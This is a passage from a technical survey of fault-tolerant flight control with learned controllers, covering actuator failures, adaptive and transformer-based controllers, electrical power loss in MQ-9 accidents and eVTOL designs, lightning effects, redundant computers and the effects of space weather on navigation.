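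At λ = 0.4 the command would have to be 12.5 newtons, more than the motor's limit. The other motors cannot make up the difference. Opposite motors must produce equal thrust to keep the drone level, and the two pairs must match to stop it yawing, so each motor must produce 5 newtons. Below λ = 0.5, no controller can hold this drone level and pointing in one direction.

If motor 1 fails, the controller can stop controlling yaw and let the drone spin. Motor 3 then has to stop, and motors 2 and 4 must carry the full weight at 10 newtons each, which leaves no thrust to correct a tilt. A drone with stronger motors has a better chance. *Fault-Tolerant Control of a Quadcopter Using Reinforcement Learning* (Qureshi, Maqsood and Din, 2025) addresses the loss of one propeller with a learned controller.

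The general condition is that some command u within the actuators' limits must satisfy

B(Λu + b) = τ

where B converts actuator outputs into forces and moments, and τ is what the flight condition requires. If no such command exists, more training cannot help. A different flight condition sometimes can. Aerodynamic forces grow with the square of airspeed, so a given deflection produces about 2.4 times the moment at 140 metres per second that it does at 90. A weakened surface may therefore be adequate at one speed and useless at another.

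### Three ways to respond

If enough control authority remains, the simplest learned controller is a fixed policy, which responds to tracking errors with the weights it had at take-off. It loses no time on diagnosis, but the same policy has to work for the healthy aircraft and every damaged version of it.

A policy with memory also keeps its weights fixed, but it can infer the fault from the last few seconds of flight. It can then issue different commands at the same airspeed and attitude, depending on how the aircraft has just responded. This works best for faults that resemble those in training.

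An adaptive network often updates only the weights in its last layer. It can adjust to effects missing from the training data if the earlier layers can represent them. However, the adjustment can become unstable, and a network that changes in service is harder to approve.

### A fixed policy on a simulated Citation

Researchers at Delft University of Technology have spent several years testing learned controllers on a detailed simulation of a Cessna Citation business jet. In *Soft Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning for Fault Tolerant Flight Control*, Dally and van Kampen (2022) used an algorithm that rewards a policy both for good flying and for some randomness in its commands, so that training explores several ways of flying the same manoeuvre.

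The controller has two policies in cascade. The outer policy turns an altitude error into a target pitch angle. The inner one adjusts the elevator, ailerons and rudder 100 times a second to follow targets for pitch, roll and sideslip, while a separate automatic throttle controls speed. Both policies were trained only on the undamaged aircraft.

On that undamaged aircraft, the controller flew climbing turns at up to 40 degrees of bank with a normalised error of 2.64 per cent. This is the average absolute error in altitude, roll and sideslip, each divided by a reference range. The figure does not describe flight with a failure. For that, the researchers simulated six cases without retraining the policies:

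| Failure | How they simulated it | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Jammed rudder | Stuck at −15 degrees | Stable climb, but roll off by about 15 degrees and pitch by 5 |
| Weakened ailerons | 70 per cent less effect | More than twice the deflection; almost normal tracking |
| Restricted elevator | Limited to 2.5 degrees either way | Good tracking; about half the normal maximum pitch rate |
| Partial loss of the tail | 70 per cent less elevator effect and pitch damping | Four times the deflection; large pitch and altitude errors |
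| Icing | 30 per cent less maximum lift, more drag | Altitude error of 20 metres; 13 per cent slower |
| Cargo shift | 300 kg moved to the back of the cabin | Stable, but a large altitude error in descent |

Part of this tolerance probably comes from the inner policy's output, which is a change in deflection of at most a hundredth of the actuator's limit at each step. If a weakened aileron leaves a roll error, the policy can keep adding deflection until the error shrinks, without any estimate of λ. After the cargo shift, however, the policy, which receives the pitch error but not the pitch angle, did not find the new elevator position needed to remove the error.

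The paper counts all six cases as successes because the aircraft stayed stable and completed the task. This standard is generous for the jammed rudder, since a 15-degree roll error would be serious near the ground.

The researchers also retrained the inner policy on each damaged aircraft to see what further improvement was possible. In five of the six cases performance stayed the same or got worse, which they attribute to the difficulty of learning on a damaged aircraft. Training was unreliable even on the healthy aircraft, where only 26 per cent of 27 trained pairs met the target of 5 per cent error. Engineers can discard a bad policy before flight, but they would have to check each replacement against every failure again.

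In 2024, Zongo and colleagues tested evolutionary variants on the same simulated aircraft. Evolutionary methods maintain a population of policies, vary their weights and keep the best performers. The researchers describe combining these methods with reinforcement learning as promising for fault tolerance but computationally demanding. They also note that reinforcement learning tends to produce noisy commands, which makes it hard to use on real actuators.

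### Neural-Fly for Fault Tolerance

The adaptive approach has been tested in flight with real motor failures. *Learning-based Minimally-Sensed Fault-Tolerant Adaptive Flight Control* describes Neural-Fly for Fault Tolerance, which O'Connell, Cho and colleagues at the California Institute of Technology developed in 2023. It extends Neural-Fly, their earlier controller for flight in strong winds, and detects a failed motor without measuring motor speed.

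A network first learned a set of basis functions, φ, from the velocity, attitude and motor commands recorded during ten minutes of manual flight. These functions represent patterns of aerodynamic force that the drone's simple model leaves out. The training data included no motor failures.

In flight, the controller estimates the missing force as φâ, where φ is a fixed set of basis functions and â is the last layer's weights. It compares this estimate with the force implied by the drone's measured motion and corrects â using a rule based on the Kalman filter, a standard method for combining predictions with noisy measurements.

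The controller also estimates the effectiveness of each motor, η̂, which plays the role of λ above. Fifty times a second it looks for the values that minimise

Σ w(measured force − predicted force)² + γ Σ|η̂ᵢ − 1|

The weight w is smaller for older measurements. The second sum is a penalty that favours sparse explanations, in which most motors are healthy. The penalty is 1γ for one dead motor and 2γ for four motors at half strength. Squared differences would give both cases the same penalty. The controller then treats any motor below a lower threshold as dead and any motor above an upper threshold as healthy, because real motors rarely keep running at greatly reduced strength.

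The method needs both estimates. When the researchers left out the aerodynamic estimate, the motor estimate worked in hover but failed in forward flight, because the method attributed aerodynamic forces to the motors. Without the motor estimate, the original Neural-Fly treated the dead motor as a missing force to be learned. Every extra newton commanded from a dead motor adds a newton to the shortfall, so the correction may never settle.

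Once the controller has identified the failed motor, it reallocates thrust among the others. It solves an optimisation problem for a new matrix that converts the required thrust, roll, pitch and yaw into motor commands. This matrix gives the drone as much torque as possible in both directions about each axis, while keeping every motor between zero and full power. The controller updates the matrix ten times a second. It still sends the failed motor its normal commands so that the estimator can compare them with the drone's response.

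The team tested this on a 9.4-kilogram drone with eight motors, flying a rectangular course at 7.5 metres per second. A script switched off one motor at a time. After the drone lost an outer motor, the new allocation settled in 0.66 seconds. The table gives the average peak error over four such failures for each controller.

| Controller | Roll | Pitch | Yaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ArduCopter autopilot (baseline) | 8.4° | 8.1° | 12.9° |
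| Original Neural-Fly | 9.9° | 9.5° | 15.7° |
| Neural-Fly for Fault Tolerance | 7.5° | 7.4° | 7.0° |
| Controller that receives the failure signal directly | 3.6° | 3.4° | 1.9° |

The average position error was 48 per cent lower than the baseline's. With the original Neural-Fly it was 74 per cent higher, so adapting to the wrong cause produced a larger error than not adapting.

Even the baseline kept the drone flying, so the experiment mainly measured how accurately the drone flew after a failure. The controller with the direct signal also had far smaller attitude errors, which suggests that designers should fit motor-speed sensors where they can. Inferring the failure from the drone's motion would still help if a propeller came off, because the motor would keep turning.

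### Inferring damage from six seconds of flight

Later work addressed fixed-wing aircraft and damage that affects much more than one actuator. In *Transformer-Based Fault-Tolerant Control for Fixed-Wing UAVs*, Giral, Gómez and colleagues (2024) used a transformer, a type of network that gives different weight to different parts of an input sequence. It uses the last 60 steps of flight, or six seconds, to directly command the throttle, ailerons, elevator and rudder to follow targets for altitude, heading and airspeed. Its parameters, about 800,000 in total, stay fixed in flight.

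Training had two stages. A "teacher" policy first learned to fly a simulated drone while the researchers varied the drone's aerodynamics, weight and balance. The teacher received the true values of these properties, which no real aircraft could measure directly. The transformer then trained on 200,000 of the teacher's recorded flights without those values, so it had to use the drone's recent responses to reproduce the teacher's success.

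The researchers tested seven failures, with 100 simulated flights for each. The hardest was a damaged wing:

| Controller | Crashes with a damaged wing |
|---|---|
| Transformer | 4% |
| Reinforcement learning with varied aircraft | 9% |
| Conventional controller with learned gains | 60% |
| Conventional controller | 92% |
| Reinforcement learning on the normal aircraft only | 100% |

Varying the aircraft in training made the largest difference among the learned controllers. The gap between 4 and 9 crashes in 100 flights could easily be chance. The policy with 9 crashes also came from an algorithm with memory, so this comparison does not isolate the value of remembering recent flight. However, the transformer followed its targets more accurately in every scenario. With the damaged wing, its altitude error was 177 feet, compared with 1,265 feet for a recurrent network trained for the same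 task.

After a simulated failure, the transformer gave more weight to time steps after the failure than to those before it. This is consistent with the transformer adjusting to the changed aircraft, but it does not show whether the network has identified a fault, or which one. Like slow sensor drift, a gradual loss of effectiveness could go undetected within the six-second window.

### Adding adaptation to a trained policy

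Controllers that learn entirely in flight have proved unreliable. Dally cites a 24 per cent failure rate for an earlier one that learned to control a simulated aircraft's altitude. Delft researchers have since combined a policy trained beforehand with a smaller part that keeps learning. The adaptive part uses incremental dual heuristic programming, which repeatedly fits a simple local model of the aircraft and uses it to adjust the commands.

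Teirlinck and van Kampen added it to a soft actor-critic policy like Dally's and reported tracking improvements over the fixed policy, including gains of 0.74 and 5.46 per cent. These modest gains suggest that most of the tracking performance came from the fixed policy. *Safe & Intelligent Control* replaces that policy with one whose training estimates the whole distribution of future rewards rather than only the average. This hybrid handled sensor noise and bias better than earlier controllers, and kept better control with weakened ailerons.

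The 2026 version also takes the spread of that distribution into account during training. A wide spread of possible rewards for a command means that the outcome is uncertain. *Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Reinforcement Learning for Fault-Tolerant Flight Control* (Garcia de Vinuesa Garcia, 2026), a master's thesis, combines a policy trained this way with the same adaptive part, to keep the policy's normal performance and still adjust when the aircraft changes. The uncertainty estimate comes from simulated flights, so it may be least reliable for a failure that the simulator represents badly.

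Konatala and colleagues' flights on a real Citation used a simpler adaptive method that did not build on a trained policy. The controller's learned parameters differed most from their normal values with the flaps at 40 degrees. It still followed its roll targets, with slight oscillation, which supports the claim that the method adapts to a changed aircraft. However, the controller needed 20 seconds or more to learn before taking control, and a pilot with a jammed surface might not have that long.

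### When a sensor fault looks like an actuator fault

An adaptive controller can mistake a gyro fault for an elevator fault. In the earlier example, the gyro read 3 degrees a second when the command should have produced 5. If the gyro is faulty and shows only 60 per cent of the true rate, a controller that relies on it will estimate the elevator's λ as 0.6 and increase the command by two-thirds. The gyro will then read the expected 5 degrees a second while the aircraft pitches at 8.3.

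An ordinary controller can make the same mistake if it keeps adding elevator until the gyro reading reaches the target. With adaptation, the wrong value of λ can also remain for some time after the gyro recovers. On a multirotor, a false estimate could also make the controller shift thrust away from a healthy motor.

Wafi's method estimates sensor and actuator faults together on a simulated quadcopter. An observer gradually attributes any persistent difference between predicted and actual readings to faults, then subtracts the estimated faults from the readings and commands. A reinforcement-learning policy, trained only on yaw and without faults, helps control the drone's attitude.

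The method can separate the faults only if they leave different traces in the readings. Wafi expresses this as a condition on the rank of a matrix, which is the number of its columns that do not duplicate information in the others:

rank [A − I, Eₐ, 0; C, 0, Eₛ] = n + r

A describes how the drone's n state variables change from one step to the next, and I is the identity matrix. C selects the quantities that sensors measure, Eₐ and Eₛ show where actuator and sensor faults enter, and r is the number of faults. The semicolon separates the two rows of blocks. One consequence is that the observer cannot separate more faults than there are measured quantities, of which there are four here.

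Wafi's linear model does not meet this condition for sensor bias. The model includes measurements of altitude, roll, pitch and yaw but leaves out horizontal movement. An altimeter that reads one metre too high therefore gives the same steady readings as an accurate altimeter on a drone hovering one metre higher. Bias in the three angle measurements causes the same problem. Wafi nevertheless reports a successful simulation with two sensor faults, which is hard to reconcile with the condition. A sudden jump in the readings might reveal the faulty sensor, since a drone cannot rise a metre between two readings, but the proof of convergence does not use this information.

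More sensors would help distinguish a weak actuator from a biased sensor. A real roll of 2 degrees accelerates a hovering drone sideways at about 0.34 metres per second squared, which satellite positioning would soon show. A false roll reading would not produce this acceleration unless the controller had already responded to it. Varying the commands also helps, because the effect of a weak actuator grows with the command and a constant sensor bias does not.

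### What the stability proofs assume

A stability proof for an adaptive controller usually shows that errors stay within some bound. For actuator faults alone, Wafi proves that the estimation error eventually falls to no more than

Mδ/(1 − ρ)

where δ is the most the fault can change in one step, ρ measures how slowly old errors die away, and M allows for temporary growth. With M = 2, ρ = 0.75 and δ = 0.01, the bound is 0.08. A fault that then stays constant has δ = 0, and the error shrinks to nothing. Disturbances such as wind add another term. The bound covers only the fault estimate, so it does not show that the learned policy will keep the drone stable while the estimate is still wrong.

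O'Connell and colleagues prove that the tracking error stays bounded if disturbances and changes in motor effectiveness are bounded. They assume that the controller can find an allocation that delivers the required forces and moments, which is not possible when too little control authority remains. Their proof for motor faults also assumes a continuous update, but the drone's computer solved a new problem 50 times a second and rounded some motors' effectiveness to fully healthy or dead. The flights therefore provide evidence about a version of the method that the proof does not exactly describe.

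Actuator limits need separate treatment. *Complex Aircraft Maneuvering using Reinforcement-Learning-Augmented Sliding Mode-Based Control* (2026) caps a learned policy's contribution and adds a conventional feedback controller strong enough to counter a stated amount of learning error and disturbance. It proves that the aircraft will stay within a certain region even when the actuators reach their limits. In simulated recoveries of an F-18, the combination made even partly trained policies usable. However, the actuator model was simplified, and the researchers chose the safety limits by experiment.

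Giral and colleagues took a less strict approach, training a second network to represent an energy-like quantity that should fall as the drone settles and penalising increases in it during training. In simulated failures, drones flown by the transformer trained with this penalty settled after a later change of target. Without the penalty, the quantity gradually rose. The penalty encourages stability in the kinds of flight that appear in the training data, but it does not rule out increases in the quantity elsewhere.

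### Simulated aircraft and chosen faults

Most of these results come from simulation, where the researchers decide what the fault is and how the aircraft responds to it. Dally and van Kampen, for instance, modelled the partial loss of a tail as a 70 per cent reduction in a few coefficients. A real tail could break unevenly, pull the aircraft to one side or shake it. Dally and van Kampen also assumed ideal sensors in all six failure cases, and tested sensor noise and gusts separately on the undamaged aircraft.

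Simulation is still a fair way to compare controllers, since each can be tested with the same damage and gusts. It is much weaker evidence of how often a controller would save a real aircraft. The 4 per cent crash rate in the transformer study applies to one simulated form of wing damage, and the rate might be very different for a slightly larger break.

The choice of faults also affects the comparison. Giral and colleagues based their seven scenarios on the work of Dally and van Kampen and on a 2024 study by Gavra and van Kampen, which trained a population of policies. Reusing scenarios makes studies easier to compare, but researchers may gradually design controllers that suit this short list. The transformer had not trained on the exact combinations of changes in the tests, but many of the individual changes were within its training ranges, including the aileron that lost half its effect.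 The damaged-wing case was a harder test because it reversed the sign of two roll coefficients, which was outside those ranges.

Flight trials so far have covered much milder conditions. The Caltech team switched off one of eight motors, and the Citation's pilots changed the flaps and landing gear in trimmed flight. A more convincing trial would use faults chosen by people outside the design team, introduce them during a manoeuvre, and combine a faulty sensor with a weakened actuator.

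## Loss of flight computers or electrical power

A controller that can compensate for a jammed control surface still needs a running computer and enough electricity to move the other surfaces. The way designers divided up the power supply largely determines how long it has both after an electrical fault.

### From the generators to the flight computers

In a typical twin-engine airliner, each engine drives a generator, and a small turbine in the tail, the auxiliary power unit, can drive another. Each generator feeds its own bus, a set of conductors that supplies a group of equipment. Switches can connect a bus that has lost power to a working generator, or isolate a bus that has a short circuit. Designers spread the flight computers across several buses so that one short circuit cannot stop them all.

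If every generator stops, batteries take over, but they may last only about half an hour. Many airliners therefore also have a ram-air turbine, a small propeller that drops into the airflow and drives a generator or a hydraulic pump. It takes a few seconds to start and supplies a fraction of normal power, so the aircraft has to disconnect some equipment, usually starting with the galleys and cabin entertainment. An essential bus continues to power what the crew needs to fly and land, including some of the flight computers, basic instruments and a radio. A learned controller will lose power when the generators stop if its computer is not on the essential bus.

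### An MQ-9 on battery power

The MQ-9A Reaper is an uncrewed military aircraft that pilots control over a satellite link. Electric motors steer it and lower its landing gear. The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* on a Reaper lost on 12 December 2014 describes a starter-generator on the engine and backup batteries that last about an hour.

At about 16:30 UTC, after several minutes of erratic generator voltage, the satellite link dropped out for a minute, probably because overvoltage protection circuits had cut it off. When the link returned, the crew in South Dakota saw a warning that the aircraft was running on batteries. The aircraft's base was about an hour away against the wind, while an emergency site was 35 minutes away with a tailwind. The crew chose the emergency site and began switching off equipment.

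The battery voltage was lower than expected, so the crew prepared to upload a route and then switch off the satellite link as well. Before they finished, the link failed again for about two minutes, possibly because their attempts to reset the generator had caused a voltage spike. With no link, the aircraft automatically turned back towards its own base. The crew regained contact, sent it to the emergency site and switched off the link at 16:47.

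The aircraft then circled near the site for about 20 minutes, because the ground crew had loaded a different software version and could not take control immediately. By the time they did, the voltage was too low to lower the landing gear safely. They flew the aircraft into nearby mountains at 17:37, 67 minutes after the generator failed. Nobody was hurt. The investigator blamed the generator failure, the software delay and the decision not to lower the gear before switching off the link.

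The automatic turn followed a preset rule that did not account for wind or remaining battery energy. A learned guidance policy could have the same flaw if its training inputs did not include battery state.

Battery voltage can be a misleading guide to how long power will last. The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* describes another MQ-9A, which crashed on 4 February 2015 after its generator failed, restarted and failed again. A landing crew took over and reported 24 volts left in the batteries, which could not recharge in flight. The aircraft can become unstable below 22 volts. The voltage was falling by 0.1 volts every five to ten minutes, and at that rate it would have taken at least 100 minutes to reach 22. About an hour after the handover, while the crew was deliberately ditching the aircraft in the sea, it lost power and the flight controls froze.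 Many batteries hold a fairly steady voltage for most of a discharge and then drop quickly, so a straight-line forecast can greatly overestimate the time left.

A separate supply for the flight controls gives much better protection. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Report* describes an MQ-9 with a second generator for its flight-critical avionics. When the starter-generator malfunctioned in September 2023, the aircraft had enough power to fly back to its launch site. But the pilot calculated the remaining flight time as if both generators had failed, and the crew left the aircraft circling near a ship. After losing its batteries and satellite link, it flew for more than two hours until it ran out of fuel.

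A second power supply gives little protection if one fault can drain both. U.S. Air Force investigators found that on 1 March 2015, a short circuit on one circuit board in an MQ-1B Predator drew more power than both alternators could generate, then emptied both batteries. An electrical fault can also stop the engine before it affects the controls. In August 2025, an MQ-9A made a forced landing after wiring chafed inside its fuel control, according to the U.S. Air Force.

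### When the same batteries supply thrust and control

An airliner that loses its generators usually still has thrust, but an electric aircraft that loses power may lose thrust and control together. The patent application *Electric Power System Architecture and Fault Tolerant VTOL Aircraft Using Same* (Bevirt and Stoll, 2021) describes a single power system that includes the propulsion units and flight computers and divides the supply among several batteries.

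Load shedding saves little energy on an electric air taxi. *eVTOL Aircraft Energy Overhead Estimation under Conflict Resolution in High-Density Airspaces* (2026) models the Joby S4 with a 136-kilowatt-hour battery, six motors that together deliver up to 690 kilowatts, and a drivetrain efficiency of 85 per cent. At full power, the motors would draw about 812 kilowatts and empty the battery in ten minutes. The avionics, cabin climate control and other auxiliary systems use only about 2 kilowatts. Switching them all off for ten minutes would save enough energy for one and a half seconds at full power.

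The designers' main task is to stop a fault on the high-voltage side from reaching the computers. Power Systems Design describes an arrangement in which two converters supply the same low-voltage line through diodes, which let current flow only one way. If one converter fails, the other continues to supply the line. However, a circuit that shares the load between them can become a single point of failure.

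Fuses can isolate a faulty battery or motor. *A review of certification compliance assessment for non-resettable protection devices* (2025) concludes that pyrofuses, which cannot be reset once they have cut a circuit, could meet airworthiness requirements in several roles, depending on where designers place them and whether one cause could trigger several of them at once. A false trip would leave a healthy motor without power for the rest of the flight.

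Each isolated fault also increases the load on the remaining components. In an ideal hover, the power a rotor needs grows with its thrust to the power 1.5. Suppose an aircraft has eight equal rotors and four batteries, and each battery supplies two opposite rotors so that losing it does not tip the aircraft. After one battery fails, the other six rotors must each produce a third more thrust, so each remaining battery must deliver 54 per cent more power and total demand rises by 15 per cent. *Rotor Failure Analysis on Winged-eVTOL Aircraft in Hover* (2026) notes that earlier research focused on whether the aircraft stays controllable and much less on these extra loads.

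A battery may be unable to deliver that power even if it has plenty of energy left. Its voltage drops as the current rises, and the equipment needs some minimum voltage to work. The maximum power is

P = V_min(V₀ − V_min)/R

where V₀ is the voltage with no load, V_min is the minimum and R is the battery's internal resistance. With V₀ = 600 volts, V_min = 480 volts and R = 0.1 ohms, the limit is 576 kilowatts. If cold or age doubles the resistance, it falls to 288. A landing that needs 400 kilowatts is then impossible.

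*Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Lithium-Ion Battery Power Capability for eVTOL Aircraft* (2025) estimates this limit with a battery model that combines physics and machine learning. The method calculates how long the battery could sustain a given power and searches for the highest power it could sustain for long enough, including for an emergency landing. A learned flight controller would benefit from this estimate as an input. A weak battery reduces the effectiveness of several or all motors at once, and the policy was not trained for this if every simulated motor delivered the commanded thrust.

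### Interruptions, sags and transients

Many electrical disturbances are much shorter than the MQ-9 failures. The figures below are examples for a 28-volt supply.

| Disturbance | Example | Possible effect on a flight computer |
|---|---|---|
| Total loss | 0 volts until landing | Stops for the rest of the flight |
| Brief interruption | 0 volts for 50 milliseconds | Continues on stored energy, or resets |
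| Voltage sag | 18 volts for 2 seconds | Slows down, resets or makes errors |
| Induced transient | Hundreds of volts for a few microseconds | Corrupted signals, a reset or permanent damage |

Capacitors inside the flight computer can power it through a brief interruption, for a time equal to their stored energy divided by the computer's power draw. If they can run a 30-watt computer for 150 milliseconds, adding a 60-watt accelerator (a chip that speeds up neural-network calculations) reduces that to 50 milliseconds.

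A computer that stays on during a disturbance may still run its program incorrectly. *Glitch in the Sky* (2026) reports that deliberately disturbing the supply voltage of a drone's flight controller sometimes made it reset and sometimes made it take no action at a battery level that should have triggered an immediate landing.

### How lightning and radio fields reach the wiring

Lightning usually enters an aircraft at one extremity and leaves at another, so its current flows through the structure between them. *Lightning, Part 2*, published in *In Compliance Magazine*, says the current in the skin can reach 200,000 amperes. The FAA's *Aircraft Electrical and Electronic System Lightning Protection* lists three ways this current can disturb the wiring.

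- **Through openings.** The current creates a magnetic field, which passes through windows and gaps in the skin. A changing field induces a voltage in any loop of wire, equal to the loop's area times the rate of change. If the field through a loop of 0.1 square metres rises by 1 millitesla in 2 microseconds, it induces 50 volts, perhaps on a line that carries 5-volt signals.
- **Along the structure.** The current creates a voltage between two points on the airframe. Across a resistance of 0.1 milliohms, 200,000 amperes produce 20 volts. Across 5 milliohms they produce 1,000. Carbon-fibre composite conducts less well than aluminium, so designers often add metal mesh.
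- **By direct contact.** If lightning strikes an antenna or an air data probe, current can flow straight into the attached wiring.

Radars and broadcast transmitters produce strong radio fields, which the aircraft's wires pick up like aerials. These fields can last much longer than a lightning transient. The FAA's *AC 20-158B* (2024) defines three standard radio environments, the first with a peak field strength of up to 3,000 volts per metre. The circular attributes the growing concern about them partly to composites that shield less and to faster, denser electronics. Accelerator chips for neural networks are both fast and dense, so they may need particularly good shielding.

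The FAA distinguishes permanent damage to a component from an upset, which is a change of electronic state that may clear by itself or need a reset. On an airliner, systems whose failure would be catastrophic must automatically recover normal operation after exposure to lightning, within a time that depends on the function and the phase of flight.

Lightning can induce transients in all of an aircraft's wiring at the same time, so spare computers are not enough protection. The prescribed tests also do not cover every case. *In Compliance Magazine* describes a lightning strike that blanked several cockpit displays on a Boeing 787. The aircraft and the displays met their certification requirements, but those requirements did not specify the electric field that lightning induces.

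### Restarting a learned controller

A frozen network keeps its weights through a reset if the computer stores them in non-volatile memory, but the computer must still restart, load the weights and check them. At 100 commands a second, a two-second restart means 200 missing commands. During that time, each actuator must hold its position, move to a preset position or follow another computer.

A policy without memory can resume as soon as it receives a valid set of readings. A recurrent network also needs its internal state, h, which it updates at every step from the previous state and the new readings, x:

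hₜ = F(hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

Training commonly starts each simulated flight with h at zero. If those flights all begin with the aircraft level and undamaged, a reset in mid-air returns h to the value that training paired with level, undamaged flight, even if the aircraft is banking with a weakened aileron.

Suppose part of the state estimates a steady disturbance, d, by the rule hₜ = 0.98hₜ₋₁ + 0.02d. After a reset to zero, the estimate takes about 150 steps to reach 95 per cent of d, which is 1.5 seconds at 100 steps a second. The transformer in Giral and colleagues' study would need six seconds to refill its input window. A reset also erases what an adaptive controller has learned in flight. Neural-Fly for Fault Tolerance would have to identify a dead motor again, and the controller on Konatala and colleagues' Citation would need another 20 seconds or more to fit its model.

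Regularly saving the network's internal state helps with slowly changing information, such as which motor has failed. It helps less with gusts, which may have passed by the time the computer restarts. A restarted computer can also copy the state from another computer, unless lightning has reset both, but it will copy any corrupted values too. Designers can prepare the policy for restarts by clearing its memory at random moments in training. They can also have a backup controller fly the aircraft until the restarted network's commands have settled.

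Automatic recovery can fail. *Electrical Malfunction Doomed Predator* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2013) reports that after an MQ-1B lost both alternators in August 2012, its onboard recovery system could not reboot the electrical system.

### Late commands and accelerator chips

A low-power mode can leave a network running but too slow to meet its deadlines. If a network needs 6 milliseconds of each 10-millisecond cycle, halving the processor's speed raises this to 12 milliseconds, and it misses every deadline. By the time a correction arrives, the aircraft's motion has changed. For an oscillation of f cycles per second, an added delay of τ seconds makes the correction lag by 360fτ degrees. At 2 cycles per second, an extra 50 milliseconds gives a lag of 36 degrees, which can make a well-damped oscillation grow.

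Losing an accelerator has a similar effect if the main processor has to take over its work, but many flight-control networks are small enough to run without one. Giral and colleagues' transformer has about 800,000 parameters and processes 60 time steps, so each command takes roughly 48 million multiplications. A modern embedded processor can manage the 480 million multiplications per second needed for ten commands a second. A network that also interprets camera images may need far more computation. Designers can put the camera network on the accelerator and the control network on the essential flight computer, provided the control network can work without the camera network's output.

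### A power budget after generator failure

Suppose a turboprop drone with electric actuators loses its only generator. Its batteries contain 1,000 usable watt-hours, and the operator reserves 100 for lowering the landing gear and landing. The table shows how long the remaining 900 last as the drone switches off electrical loads in sequence.

| Switched off so far | Remaining draw | Time available |
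|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,500 W | 36 minutes |
| Cameras and other mission equipment (750 W) | 750 W | 1 hour 12 minutes |
| Satellite link as well (300 W) | 450 W | 2 hours |
| Learned controller's accelerator as well (60 W) | 390 W | 2 hours 18 minutes |

The remaining 390 watts supply the actuators (250), a short-range radio (60), the sensors (50) and a flight computer with a simpler controller (30).

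Switching off the accelerator gains 18 minutes. If the nearest runway is 90 minutes away, the drone can keep the learned controller, which is the better choice if that controller is compensating for damage. If the runway is 2 hours and 10 minutes away, the drone can reach it only with the simpler controller. Switching to the simpler controller is safest early, in steady flight, because falling voltage might otherwise shut down the accelerator mid-turn.

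The actuators drain the batteries more than the accelerator does. Zongo and colleagues noted that reinforcement learning tends to produce noisy commands. If these commands raise the actuators' average draw by a quarter, they add 62 watts, slightly more than the accelerator uses. The landing crew of the MQ-9 in February 2015 also worried that every control input could drain the batteries further.

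### Running the controller on several computers

Three computers with a voter can tolerate the loss of one. Suppose each has a probability p of failing in a given hour. The voter loses its majority if two fail, and the probability of that is approximately

3p² + βp

where β is the share of failures whose cause also stops the other computers. With p = 1 in 10,000 and no shared causes, the result is 3 in 100 million. If just 1 per cent of failures have a shared cause, such as a common power supply, this adds 1 in a million, over 30 times as much. The formula covers random hardware failures, not a training flaw that every copy shares.

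The simplest way to compare identical copies is to require exactly the same output. However, two healthy computers can disagree slightly because computers round their results and some parallel chips do not always add a network's terms in the same order. In single-precision arithmetic, which keeps about seven digits, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 if the computer adds first and 1 if it subtracts first. The computers also need the same sensor readings, which the A330's two channels did not always have on Qantas 72.

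A voter can allow a small difference between the computers' outputs, but with recurrent networks the difference may grow. If an initial gap of one millionth increases by 10 per cent at each step, it reaches 0.014 after 100 steps and exceeds 1 after 150. Designers can prevent this by fixing the order of the arithmetic or using integers. They can also have the computers exchange their internal states regularly, though a corrupted state can then spread from one computer to the others.

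*Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning* (2020) found that the classification networks it tested gave reproducible results, so the researchers paired networks with different numerical precision instead of identical copies. They labelled the output "undecided" when the two networks disagreed. That output would not be enough for a flight controller, because a control surface needs a command in every cycle.

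Dissimilar networks are meant to avoid shared flaws. *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (2025) suggests varying the architecture, the subset of training data or the starting weights. The networks may still have the same gaps. For example, if none of the training data includes a frozen airspeed sensor, three different networks may all mishandle one.

Evidence from ordinary software suggests that diversity helps, but much less than it would if failures were independent. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had AI coding agents write 48 programs to the same specification and ran them on a million random inputs. On average, a single program failed 387 times, and a group of three with majority voting failed 131 times. If the failures had been independent, the groups would have averaged fewer than one. Many of the shared failures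 occurred where the specification was difficult or ambiguous.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) measures the benefit of voting as the share of the possible gain that it achieves:

(reliability with voting − average reliability of one version) / (reliability if failures were independent − average reliability of one version)

For Ron and colleagues' averages, this comes to about 0.66. Voting removed two-thirds of the failures, which is worthwhile, but the remaining rate was nearly 300 times what it would be if the programs failed independently. These were conventional programs, and dissimilar flight-control networks could do better or worse.

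Dissimilar controllers are also harder to vote on because two good policies can choose different manoeuvres. If an aircraft is upside down, one policy may roll left and another right, and the average of their commands is no roll. The voter can avoid this by following one policy until the manoeuvre is complete, but until then the other policies are only backups.

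## What geomagnetic storms do to navigation, heading and radio

Even perfectly matched flight computers will steer an aircraft to the wrong place if they receive a false position or heading. Carrying three satellite-navigation receivers protects against a broken receiver, but a disturbance high in the atmosphere can make all three wrong together because it alters the signals before they reach the aircraft. Most such disturbances begin at the Sun and are known as space weather, which includes several kinds of event that affect aircraft in different ways.

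### Flares, radiation storms and geomagnetic storms

A solar flare is a flash of X-rays and other radiation. A radiation storm is a burst of energetic particles, mostly protons. A geomagnetic storm usually begins when a coronal mass ejection, a cloud of solar material and magnetic field, reaches Earth and disturbs the planet's magnetic field. One eruption can cause all three. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) rates each on its own scale from 1 to 5.

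| | Solar flare | Radiation storm | Geomagnetic storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to reach Earth | 8 minutes | Minutes to hours | About one to three days |
| Typical duration | Minutes to hours | Hours to days | Hours to days |
| Main effect on aviation | Long-range radio fails on the sunlit side of Earth | Long-range radio fails near the poles; sometimes more radiation at flight altitude | Errors in satellite navigation and compasses; poor long-range radio |
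| Official scale | R1 to R5 | S1 to S5 | G1 to G5 |
| What the scale measures | Peak X-ray strength | Flux of particles above 10 MeV | Kp, a global index of magnetic disturbance |

An MeV (million electronvolts) is a unit of particle energy. Flux increases tenfold with each step on the S scale, from 10 particles per square centimetre per second per steradian (a unit of solid angle) at S1 to 100,000 at S5. The G scale runs from Kp 5 to Kp 9. NOAA expects G5 conditions on about four days in each 11-year solar cycle and G4 conditions on about 60 days.

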